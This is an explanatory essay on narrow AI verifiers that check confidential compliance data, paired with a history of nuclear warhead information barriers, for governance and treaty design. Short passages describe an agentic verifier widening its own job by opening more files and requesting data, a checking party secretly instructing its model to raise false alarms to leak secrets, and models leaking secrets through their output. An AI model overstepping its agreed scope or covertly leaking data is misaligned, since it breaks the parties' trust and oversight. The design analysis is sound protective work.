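# Keeping AI verifiers narrow: fixed questions, short answers and limits on growth

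## What an AI verifier is and how its job can grow

An AI verifier is an AI system that reads one party's confidential data and reports to another party whether the first is keeping an agreement. The parties might be two companies, a company and its regulator, or two rival states with a treaty. Interest in AI verifiers has grown mostly out of proposals to regulate AI, because the evidence of compliance in that field (model weights, training code, logs of customer queries) is also what its owner least wants to reveal.

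The checked party is the one being examined, and the checking party is the one that relies on the answer. Much of the literature calls the checked party the "prover" and uses "verifier" for the checking party, not for the AI system. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security tradeoff between the two parties, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance is thought to also make that state less secure. Without proof, a state that holds back cannot know whether its rival is doing the same, so neither signs a deal that both would have liked.

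Human inspectors are the traditional solution, but an inspector who has seen a secret training method cannot forget it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software can avoid this problem, because programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and all sides can read every byte of it before it runs. This is true of ordinary code but only partly true of a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

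### Why the checker has to be an AI

Ordinary cryptography already lets two parties compute on secrets. For example, two millionaires can learn which of them is richer without revealing their balances to each other. But the question has to be written as arithmetic or logic, such as whether a number is below a threshold or two files match. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between such questions and the ones people want to ask. A competent programmer could judge in an afternoon whether a body of code implements the algorithm in a given paper, but that question can't practically be written as a formula. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the medical example of deciding whether free-text notes on a patient's chest pain fit a diagnosis of stable angina. A language model can answer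 that question. In principle, the model itself could run under encryption, but Duddu and He report that current methods take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or piece of a word), so they run the model on readable data inside protected hardware.

An AI verifier adds to ordinary software the ability to judge unstructured material such as code, logs and documents. An experiment by Rowstron gives some idea of how good that judgement is. Rowstron treated the public code of 21 computer science papers as if it were private and had an AI auditor, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answer true-or-false questions about it. When the questioner held a randomly chosen wrong paper, the audit concluded in all 21 cases that the code did not implement it. With the right paper, most verdicts were "yes", and the few unexpected ones seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them. The auditor did less well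 on vaguer questions about whether the code looks complete, is of production quality or handles its cryptography properly. Those answers should not depend on which paper the questioner holds, but 18 of the 63 changed between the two runs.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes the whole arrangement. One organisation wants to make believable claims about its work to another without opening its files. The two jointly contract an AI auditor and specify the questions. The auditor reviews all the first organisation's data, asks for anything that seems important and missing, and writes a report covering its conclusions, whether it had proper access, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both organisations receive the report, and the operator deletes the data. Forethought considers this technically hard because the useful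 versions need very high reliability, and guesses that legal, financial and supply-chain audits could come early.

The questions agreed in advance and the deletion at the end keep parts of this sketch narrow. But the auditor also decides for itself what else to look at and writes prose, so it can learn and pass on almost anything.

### Enclaves, attestation and hash commitments

Most designs rest on three pieces of existing technology.

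An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory would find only encrypted data. The protection assumes that the manufacturer and the operator do not collude.

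Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the exact software it has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes at all, and signs it together with a random number (a nonce) that the recipient has just chosen. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old statement. Duddu and He write the signature as σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(Code), nonce), where sk is the secret key inside the chip. The recipient checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A match identifies the program, but somebody still has to read the program to determine whether it is harmless.

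A hash commitment applies the same fingerprinting to data. The checked party hands over a file's fingerprint but keeps the file. If the file later goes into the verifier, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint and detects any change. In Rowstron's prototype, the checked party fingerprints every file before the first question, and the audit aborts if a fingerprint doesn't match. A commitment can't show that a file was accurate in the first place, so a log that was false when it was fingerprinted would still pass this check.

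### Two states and a list of models

Suppose that states A and B commit to running only AI models from an agreed list in their declared data centres. Each data centre logs every job it runs. Each week, the verifier examines 3,000 randomly chosen jobs from each state's logs and sends the other state one answer: "compliant", "not compliant" or "cannot tell". Each state is therefore both a checked party and a checking party.

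The closest published design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic. The owner stores the records, and the rival state receives only signed hashes of them. The rival can then challenge the owner to enter a random subset of the records into a sealed evaluation environment, which releases a result in a format both sides agreed beforehand. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial chip vendors, so the design has several independently sourced machines repeat the security-critical computations and compare results, rather than relying on any one enclave.

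Many of the 3,000 jobs will be easy to check because the fingerprint of the model in the record matches one on the list. The verifier needs judgement when a script loads a listed model and then adds extra weights to it, or when a job logged as a weather simulation looks a lot like training.

If a share *p* of all logged jobs break the rule, the chance that a week's sample of 3,000 jobs contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rule, the chance is about 95 per cent. If one in 10,000 does, it is 26 per cent in one week and about 95 per cent over ten weeks. These figures assume that the log is complete and that the verifier recognises any violation it reads. Cankaya, drawing on work in cryptography by Aumann and Lindell, argues that such odds can be enough, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if the other side catches it even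 once. The state will hold back when the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain.

### How the job grows

Creep is the growth of a system's questions, answers, powers, stored data or users beyond what the parties agreed. Legal scholars call it function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. The paper defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change can be transformative because small extensions, each of which looks like more of the same, can add up to a different kind of system without the debate that a new system would have provoked.

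A writer for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions like this one attribute creep only to technical properties, and that people too often treat creep as an exception. The writer argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that creep is how they normally work. This seems the better description of AI verifiers, because a language model can be given a new job with a new sentence in its instructions, while a radiation detector would need new hardware. *Auditor in a box* (Rinberg, 2026) makes the same point about the tools AI companies use to monitor their users' conversations. The classifier that detects bioweapon synthesis could detect political affiliation instead if it were given a different description of what to look for.

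In the case of A and B, the verifier would answer more questions if, after identifying the model, it also reported whether the job served a military purpose. Its answers might become richer if B complained, fairly, that "not compliant" alone gives it nothing to raise with A, and the parties added a paragraph of explanation, which could reveal a secret. The verifier would gain power to act if engineers connected it to the data centre so that a violation stopped the job at once. It would store data for longer if it kept doubtful jobs to compare with the next month's. It would have more users if A's tax authority, or an ally of B's, asked to see the results.

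There is a decent argument for each of these changes, but their effects compound. If the verifier stores past jobs, a question the parties add in the fourth year can be applied to records from the first. New users bring new questions. Explanations make the records useful to people who could never have read the logs, and a connection to the switch lets the verifier's answers trigger a shutdown. A and B would then own a machine that can read, record and halt computing in two countries, an authority that nobody decided to create. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power. They urge particular caution with mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

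Pressure to widen a verifier's job can come from people with good reasons. Whoever operates the system will want to spread its cost across more uses, and Harack sees an advantage in a single set of verification tools that could show compliance with corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements. Cankaya wants evidence rich enough to screen, in principle, "for any governance objective", and screening software that the parties can reprogram without new hardware, because rules on AI will change faster than data centres can be rebuilt. That is a reasonable engineering requirement, but it also means that the hardware does little to limit what the verifier can be used for.

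One party may expand the verifier's job alone and in secret. A commenter on Rinberg's post imagines a checking party that supplies its own model and secretly instructs it to raise a false alarm if the other side uses a certain training technique. The alarm would be overturned on appeal, but the checking party would already have learned that the other side uses the technique. The commenter thinks this leak may be tolerable because it amounts to a few bits of information.

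It is harder to prevent the parties from agreeing to widen the verifier's job. In the protocol of *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), any change of scope needs new signatures from both the monitor and the monitored party, so neither can widen the job alone. But this does not protect the citizens of A and B if both governments decide that the verifier should also look for dissidents. Forethought worries more generally that companies could use confidential coordination technology to collude against the public, or that a small group could use it to plot a coup.

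Lastly, the system may widen its own job. An agentic verifier chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal, for example by using tools. If its builders have trained it to find violations, it may open more files, keep notes and request more data because these steps serve that goal, without any hidden purpose. Forethought's auditor already requests whatever seems to be missing, by design.

### Five limits

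A narrow verifier answers each form of creep with a restriction that engineers can build in from the start.

| Form of creep | Limit | How the limit blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Fixed questions | The parties write the questions down before the checks begin, and the machine accepts no others. |
| Richer answers | Answers of a few bits | A simple filter after the model releases only items from the answer set, the complete list of permitted outputs. |
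| Power to act | No power to act | The machine has no tool or connection with which to change anything outside itself. People decide what follows from an answer. |
| Longer storage | Deletion after each check | The machine is stateless: it keeps nothing from one check to the next. |
| More users | Code that every party can inspect | The code names the recipients, so adding one changes the fingerprint in the attestation. |

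The pairing in the last row is slightly too simple. Inspection also supports the other four limits, since B has no reason to believe that the questions are fixed or the data deleted unless it can examine the code that ensures this. But inspection is only a partial defence against new users, because B can forward the weekly answer to anyone. The damage stays small because there are only three possible answers.

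### Machines and proposals in late 2026

No pair of states runs anything like the A and B system, but researchers have built prototypes. Rinberg's prototype runs in a real enclave, with open-source code and a plan that both parties sign, though Rinberg describes it as basic and not yet ready for regular use. Rowstron only emulated the enclave, on an ordinary desktop processor, and sent the data to a remote commercial model for analysis. Duddu and He report a proof of concept across three applications, building on a proposal by Shumailov and colleagues for "trusted capable model environments". They found that a model inside an enclave can still leak secrets through what it writes.

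Two pilots have tested the underlying hardware as a way for organisations to work with each other's secrets. In 2024 the UK's AI safety institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested the method with five rows of data on GPT-2, a small model that had long been public. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a larger trial in August, in which outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model with questions that Google could not see. Both pilots put private test questions to a model, which is easier than having a model judge private records.

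For treaties, researchers have produced designs and estimates. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and MIRI's *Summary* of treaty mechanisms (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. More than 100 researchers came to the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting in May on the assurance and verification of AI development. The field is still young, and its most thoroughly engineered precedent, the information barrier, comes from nuclear arms control. An information barrier measures a secret object such as a warhead and releases only an agreed, non-secret result.

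## A precedent: warhead inspection machines that show only a red or green light

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and counted warheads only through the vehicles that carry them. Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* how the two states checked each other's declarations with satellites and with on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or that required states to dismantle them, would need a way to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Otherwise a state could deliver dummies for destruction and keep its arsenal.

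Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a container and can be detected outside. The readings depend on how much of each material is inside and how it is arranged, so an expert could use them to reconstruct parts of the design. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, warn that details such as miniaturisation techniques could help other states or non-state groups build better weapons. An information barrier is meant to keep such details hidden by taking the whole measurement but showing only a green or red light.

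Arms controllers call the checked party the host and the checking party the inspector.

### From the detector to the light

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a complete barrier built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. The barrier is simple enough to understand in full.

The detector is a crystal of sodium iodide. A gamma ray that strikes the crystal produces a flash of light, brighter for rays of higher energy, and a sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse. A card inside the computer measures the height of each pulse and assigns it to one of 256 energy channels, and the computer keeps a tally for each channel. The computer stops counting after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes. The tallies form a spectrum, which must be kept secret inside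 the machine.

The program then calibrates itself. Welding rods that contain thorium surround the crystal and emit gamma rays of a known energy, and the program rescales the spectrum until that peak sits in channel 226. Next it merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with 12 stored numbers from an earlier measurement of a trusted item:

χ² = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)² / T<sub>i</sub>

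Here M<sub>i</sub> is the new count in bin *i* and T<sub>i</sub> is the stored one. If the stored count is 10,000, a new count of 10,100 adds 1 to the total and a new count of 10,500 adds 25. The host and inspector agree on a limit before the inspection, and an item passes if its total is below that limit. The prototype displays its result on a monitor, but Kütt and Glaser expect a version for real inspections to have a few small lights instead.

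This machine has several of the limits that a narrow AI verifier needs. It can answer only one question, its answer is a single bit, and it cannot act on the result. However, it is not stateless, because it stores 12 numbers that come from a warhead and are secret.

### Certification and authentication

A barrier has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) distinguishes certification, in which the host makes sure that the machine reveals nothing secret, from authentication, in which the inspector makes sure that the machine works as designed and that the light reflects a genuine measurement.

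The host worries about side channels, which can be accidental. A fault might put raw data on the display, or a light that comes on slightly late might carry a message. The inspector worries about a hidden switch that turns the light green regardless of what is in the container. In the previous section's example of states A and B, A needs certification because the AI verifier reads its logs, and B needs authentication because it relies on the verifier's answer of "compliant".

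It is hard to satisfy both the host and the inspector because each would like to be the last to handle the machine. The inspector would ideally take it home after the inspection and open it up, but by then its memory may hold traces of a real warhead's spectrum. Kütt and Glaser count a system as successful if the host would not object to measurements on secret items and the inspector would have high confidence in the result, which could require access to the equipment afterwards. They conclude that no system in thirty years had met both conditions.

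Random selection helps the host catch tampered equipment. Kowitt and colleagues borrow a scheme from Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). The inspector supplies *n* copies of the equipment. The host sets two aside at random and takes the rest apart to look for tampering, and the parties then use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. That is the chance that, if two copies are doctored, both are left over. A single doctored copy among ten would be left over one time in five, so the scheme protects the host well only if the inspector needs both copies to cheat.

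### Two ways to recognise a warhead

Under the attribute method, the parties agree on a list of properties that a warhead should have, and the machine tests for each. The Russian-built AVNG, one of the best-known attribute systems, tested whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Bomb designers want little plutonium-240, so a low ratio indicates weapons-grade material. The method needs no stored secrets, and the inspector can test the machine with ordinary plutonium samples.

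Its weakness is that the host knows the thresholds and therefore, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out, exactly which ways of removing material will go undetected. Suppose a warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium, a figure that the United States has declassified as hypothetically enough for one bomb. The host could remove 1.9 kg and the rest would still pass. A tighter attribute test would detect smaller removals but reveal more about the warhead. A threshold of 3.9 kg would expose the theft, but a green light on an intact warhead would then show that it holds at least that much.

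The template method records the radiation signature of a reference item and checks whether later items match it, as the Apple IIe does, without relying on absolute values. It can distinguish one type of warhead from another and reveal missing material, and it can work with little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that TRIS, a template system from Sandia National Laboratories, uses just 16 numbers.

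A host can defeat a template by supplying a false reference. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), stress that every measurement is useful only if the template is authentic. The usual proposal is for the inspector to choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state would be unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The parties must then guard that warhead, or the stored record of it, as long as inspections continue.

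Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report broad agreement that templates suit inspections of many items of one type and are harder to cheat, while attributes suit inspections of mixed types. An AI verifier that compares a model's fingerprint with an agreed list uses a template and, as with warhead templates, the check depends on whether the reference model belonged on the list.

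### Thirty years of prototypes

Yan and Glaser trace the history to 1988, when Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology). They list it as a template system, but Kütt and Glaser classify it as an attribute system. The table lists the main machines that followed and what their builders demonstrated.

| Machine | Date | Method | Trials and results |
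|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (US) | Proposed 1988 | Histories disagree | US agencies used it to check warheads and components in exercises during the 1990s. |
| TRIS (US) | 1999–2001 | Template | It reliably identified types of weapons and components at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant. |
| AMS/IB (US) | August 2000 | Six plutonium attributes | US experts demonstrated it to Russian officials at Los Alamos, and it confirmed all six. |
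| AVNG (Russia, with US support) | Demonstrated June 2009 | Three plutonium attributes | Its builders ran it on multi-kilogram plutonium samples before a joint audience in Sarov, Russia. |
| UK-Norway barrier | From 2007 | Attributes | One prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material. Another aimed to measure plutonium isotopes. |
| Apple IIe barrier (Princeton) | 2019 | Template | It separated two sets of laboratory sources in 150 measurements of each. |

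The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and got closer to real use than any other effort. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the aim was for Russia and the United States to place secret forms of material from weapons under permanent monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The three parties agreed on a workable technical model and drafted a model legal agreement. Shea writes that after elections in both countries, the new administrations chose to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The Russian and American laboratories finished the AVNG years later under a separate agreement.

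The UK-Norway Initiative was the first to include a state without nuclear weapons. That made secrecy harder to manage, because Norway has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and Britain has promised not to help others get them. The partners therefore practised on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained cobalt-60 and sodium-22 instead of plutonium, so that they could discuss every technical question openly. They also published the inspection machine's software and circuit diagrams so that anyone could examine the design.

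China has worked on the same problem independently. Yan and Glaser report that China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry completed an attribute system in 2011 that tests plutonium components for six properties, much as AMS/IB did.

Most of these machines were less simple than their designers intended. AMS/IB needed five computers, four to collect data and one to combine the results. The American system that followed it, NG-AMS, ran on Windows XP, an operating system far too large for either party to read in full, but its designers put the barrier itself on a separate 8-bit microcontroller with a small custom program. An AI verifier could use the same arrangement. Its model would send its output through a gate small enough for everyone to check. Such a gate can help the host by limiting what leaves the machine, but it does much less for the inspector because it can't detect a false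 "pass" from the computer behind it.

### Electronics that both sides can understand

Princeton chose the Apple IIe to avoid this complexity. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes, less than two pages of plain text. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors, so an inspector can compare the chip with an independent reference.

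Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody making home computer chips forty years ago could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection system that did not yet exist. This argument is persuasive for chips that are old, but the 6502 is still being made, so someone has to establish the age of each particular chip. Kütt and Glaser list X-ray microscopy and proof of a component's age among the things they had yet to try.

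To test the machine, they used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a fake. The χ² totals for the two fell into clearly separate groups. The experiment shows that very old hardware can do the calculation, though small laboratory sources are much simpler than warheads.

Kowitt and colleagues object that even a vintage computer has programmable logic and stored software that somebody must authenticate. Their analog barrier has no computer, only about 500 parts such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or cut open. (*Passive high explosive neutron inspection*, a proposal for detecting the explosive in a warhead, also relies on an analog barrier.) In the Kowitt system, a generator fires short pulses of neutrons through the item. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so arrival time indicates energy, and each isotope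 absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies. Uranium-235, for instance, absorbs strongly at 8.8 electronvolts, which corresponds to an arrival time of about 56 microseconds in this apparatus.

The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds. In a separate run, it counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, of which uranium absorbs few. It shorts all other pulses to ground before anything can record them. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations. The inspector sees the counts on a row of lights, so the machine releases more than one bit. To keep the counts from revealing the amount of uranium, the host places a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam for both the reference and the item under inspection.

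Raw detector pulses pass through only 15 of the parts, and the host most needs to check these. The neutron generator, the detector and the cables also need checking, but Kowitt and colleagues leave that to later work.

They consider it a drawback that measuring a different part of the spectrum requires physical changes to the circuit, whereas a computer needs only new instructions. This is an advantage against creep, because a party that wanted the machine to answer another question would have to open it up. A language model cannot run on 500 parts or on a 6502, so only the gate at an AI verifier's output could be simple enough to have this protection.

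### Checking a secret without measuring it

Every barrier described so far detects something secret and is then meant to contain it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a machine that never records the secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

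Their 2012 paper explains it with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts their marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out what that number was.

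For warheads, the host loads a set of neutron detectors with counts before the inspection, out of the inspector's sight. In one hypothetical setup, three detectors sit behind a warhead and a neutron source sits in front of it. With nothing in the way, each detector would register 1,200 neutrons. A genuine warhead blocks some of them, so only 300, 700 and 500 reach the three detectors. The host knows these numbers and preloads the detectors with the differences from 1,200, which are 900, 500 and 700.

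| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Host's preload | 900 | 500 | 700 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| **Total for the genuine warhead** | **1,200** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 450 | 700 | 500 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,350** | **1,200** | **1,200** |

If the item is genuine, the inspector reads about 1,200 on every detector, the number both sides agreed on in advance. The readings typically vary by chance by about 35, the square root of 1,200. The preloads contain the same kind of chance variation, so the inspector learns nothing from the noise either. With the fake, the first detector reads 150 too high, more than four times the usual variation.

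The host might try to pair each fake with a preload made to match it. To prevent this, the host first presents the detector sets, and the inspector then decides at random which set goes with which item, including a trusted reference warhead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the odds. Suppose there are ten items, nine of them fakes, and the host has prepared nine fake preloads and one genuine one. Everything matches only if the genuine preload happens to go with the reference, which has a chance of 1 in 10. If a mismatched test still misses the difference 10 per cent of the time, the host escapes with probability

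1/10 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.19

A second, independent round would reduce this to about 4 per cent.

The same paper reports the first physical demonstration. Philippe and colleagues used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, hid them under a hood and fired neutrons at them. Seven tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets stood behind the cubes. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the tubes store a count without electronics, and the host can preload them by exposing them to neutrons beforehand. The expected total was 1,191 bubbles per tube over ten runs.

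For the correct arrangement of cubes, the totals varied about as much as chance would predict. Swapping the arrangement from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one each produced a deviation that chance would almost never cause. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine item would deviate that much about once in 77 tests. A limit strict enough to catch this fake would therefore raise a false alarm on more than 1 per cent of genuine items, unless the parties repeated the test. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but does not establish how well the method would work on warheads.

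*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a review of the proposal by a Sandia team, identifies a more basic problem. The method reveals nothing only when the item passes. In the example above, the inspector who reads 1,350 learns how the fake differs from a real warhead at that spot. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show 900, 500 and 700, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,200 to get the image of the real warhead. A slight misalignment, repeated over many inspections, could also leak the design even though each test passed.

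Philippe and colleagues see the risk of leakage as a possible deterrent, because a host who cheats endangers its own secrets. But an honest host with a faulty neutron source runs the same risk. The inspector will also want to see the machine reject a fake, which might expose the preload too. The Sandia team suggests shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector learns only whether any count is wrong, not where. The team was unsure whether the spread of the counts could still reveal something.

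The Sandia team saw no way to avoid using a trusted reference warhead, which has to be present at every inspection. Without one, the test shows only that the items are alike, and they could all be equivalent to an empty container.

Researchers at MIT have developed a related method, which Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues first described in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. The host physically scrambles the measurement before the inspector sees it, for instance with a secret foil, which Kowitt and colleagues later used. The same foil stays in place for the reference and the item under inspection, so the inspector can compare the two readings without knowing what either would have been without the foil. Engel and Danagoulian showed experimentally that a neutron version responds to both the isotopes in an object and its shape.

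### A neural network in place of the reference warhead

A nuclear barrier that uses a neural network instead of a fixed comparison is more like an AI verifier. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) from the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose this change to remove the need for a reference warhead. They object that an inspector cannot be sure the reference is real, that its secrets might leak, and that it can confirm only warheads of the same design.

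In their simulations, a neutron source causes uranium in the item to split and release more neutrons. These pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes, 60 per cent of which contain plastic rods in a random pattern that the host chooses and keeps secret. The plate scrambles the image before it reaches a grid of bubble detectors. A neural network reads the bubble counts and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake. The host and inspector together simulate the training data and seal the trained program.

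The fakes included a warhead with its uranium enrichment cut to 49 per cent and one with 4 kg of uranium missing. Lyu and colleagues also tested loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a real warhead, and the network accepted them. They count this as a success because it suggests that the network ignores the details of the design. But it also means that the network is performing an attribute test, checking whether there is enough highly enriched uranium. A host could pass by presenting loose uranium and keep the warhead.

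The network also makes authentication harder. An inspector can work through the χ² formula by hand and see why an item failed, but cannot do the same with a network's weights. Joint training lets both sides influence what the network learns, but it also gives the host a copy to experiment on. With enough attempts, the host might find an object that is not a warhead but still produces a 1. Designers of AI verifiers face the same problem on a much larger scale.

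### Why no treaty has used one

No arms control treaty has ever relied on a warhead information barrier. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another party. The machines have been used within one country. Glaser, Barak and colleagues note that Pantex has used an earlier version of TRIS since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in their containers. At Pantex, the owner of the secret also operates the machine, so nobody has to convince a rival that the light can be trusted.

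Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Politics seems to have mattered at least as much, because the governments abandoned the Trilateral Initiative while its technical work was advancing. Yan and Glaser give another example from the 1990s, when American researchers turned to attribute systems partly to check plutonium headed for a new Russian storage site at Mayak. Russia then decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into non-secret forms. This removed the need for a barrier, but it also left inspectors unable to tell whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

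As long as treaties counted missiles and bombers, governments did not need these machines and had little reason to accept an imperfect one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kütt and Glaser had hoped to have a trusted barrier ready for the next chance for deep cuts, since negotiators are unlikely to wait while engineers develop one.

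## Fixing the questions in advance

Unlike an information barrier, which can answer only the question its builders wired into it, a language model will attempt any question it receives. The parties to an AI agreement therefore have to write their questions down and stop the model from accepting others. Writing the questions is itself hard, because treaties tend to state goals, but a model can check only evidence.

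Baker and colleagues treat turning a goal into a test as a separate, unsolved problem. Their methods can verify any rule that someone can state as a measurable property of AI models, data or code. For example, a limit on military AI might be written as a limit on training with weapons data. But they note that small-scale AI, which their methods may not detect, is often enough for narrow military tasks. A state could therefore pass every check and still have the weapons the treaty was meant to limit.

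### From a rule to a list of questions

States A and B start with an easier rule, which is that their declared data centres may run only models on an agreed list. To turn this rule into questions, they first choose an observable, the evidence that will determine whether a job followed the rule. A job leaves several traces, including the files of model weights it loads, its code, and the text that customers send and receive. Weights and code show fairly directly which model ran. Customers' text is a poor guide to which model ran and is far more private, so A and B leave it out.

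Then they write the test. Three questions would cover most jobs:

1. Does every weight file that the job loaded have a fingerprint on the list?
2. Does the job's code add to those weights or alter them?
3. If the job declares no model, does its code run or train one anyway?

Ordinary software can answer question 1. The other two need a language model that can read code.

The test also has to turn 3,000 results into one weekly answer, and a careless rule for doing so can ruin the agreement. If one flagged job makes the week "not compliant" and the verifier wrongly flags one honest job in 1,000, an honest state would fail about 95 per cent of its weeks (1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>). To limit false alarms to one week in twenty, the verifier could wrongly flag no more than about one honest job in 58,000. A and B could have the verifier re-examine each flagged job before it counts, but the same model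 may well make the same mistake twice.

The machine accepts only records from the weekly sample, in a fixed format and below a maximum length, and only if they match the fingerprints the owner handed over earlier. Limits on input also offer some protection against bad questions, because a verifier that never receives customers' conversations can't pick out dissidents from them.

Borderline cases will probably take the longest to negotiate. For example, a compressed copy of a listed model behaves almost like the original but has a different fingerprint, a spam filter is technically a neural network, and some jobs crash before they load anything. A and B might decide that compressed copies need their own entries on the list, that networks below a certain size do not count, and that a crashed job passes. They write each decision into the question as a worked example.

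Finally, both states sign a single file containing the questions, the examples, the input format, the permitted answers and the fingerprint of the language model. The fingerprint is necessary because a different model may interpret the same question differently.

A poor wording of question 2 might be:

> Report any AI activity in this data centre that seems inconsistent with the agreement.

A better one is:

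> Does the code in this record load, add or alter any model weights other than the files whose fingerprints appear in Annex 1? Answer YES, NO or CANNOT TELL. Answer CANNOT TELL if part of the code is missing. Do not consider who ran the job or why.

The poor wording doesn't specify the evidence, encourages an essay-length answer, and leaves the model to decide what "seems inconsistent" means. The verifier's job would also grow without anyone editing the question, whenever the agreement grew or someone installed a model that flags inconsistencies more readily. The better wording avoids these problems, but the question may still be hard to answer. For example, A's engineers could disguise extra weights as a table of rainfall data, and the verifier would have to detect this.

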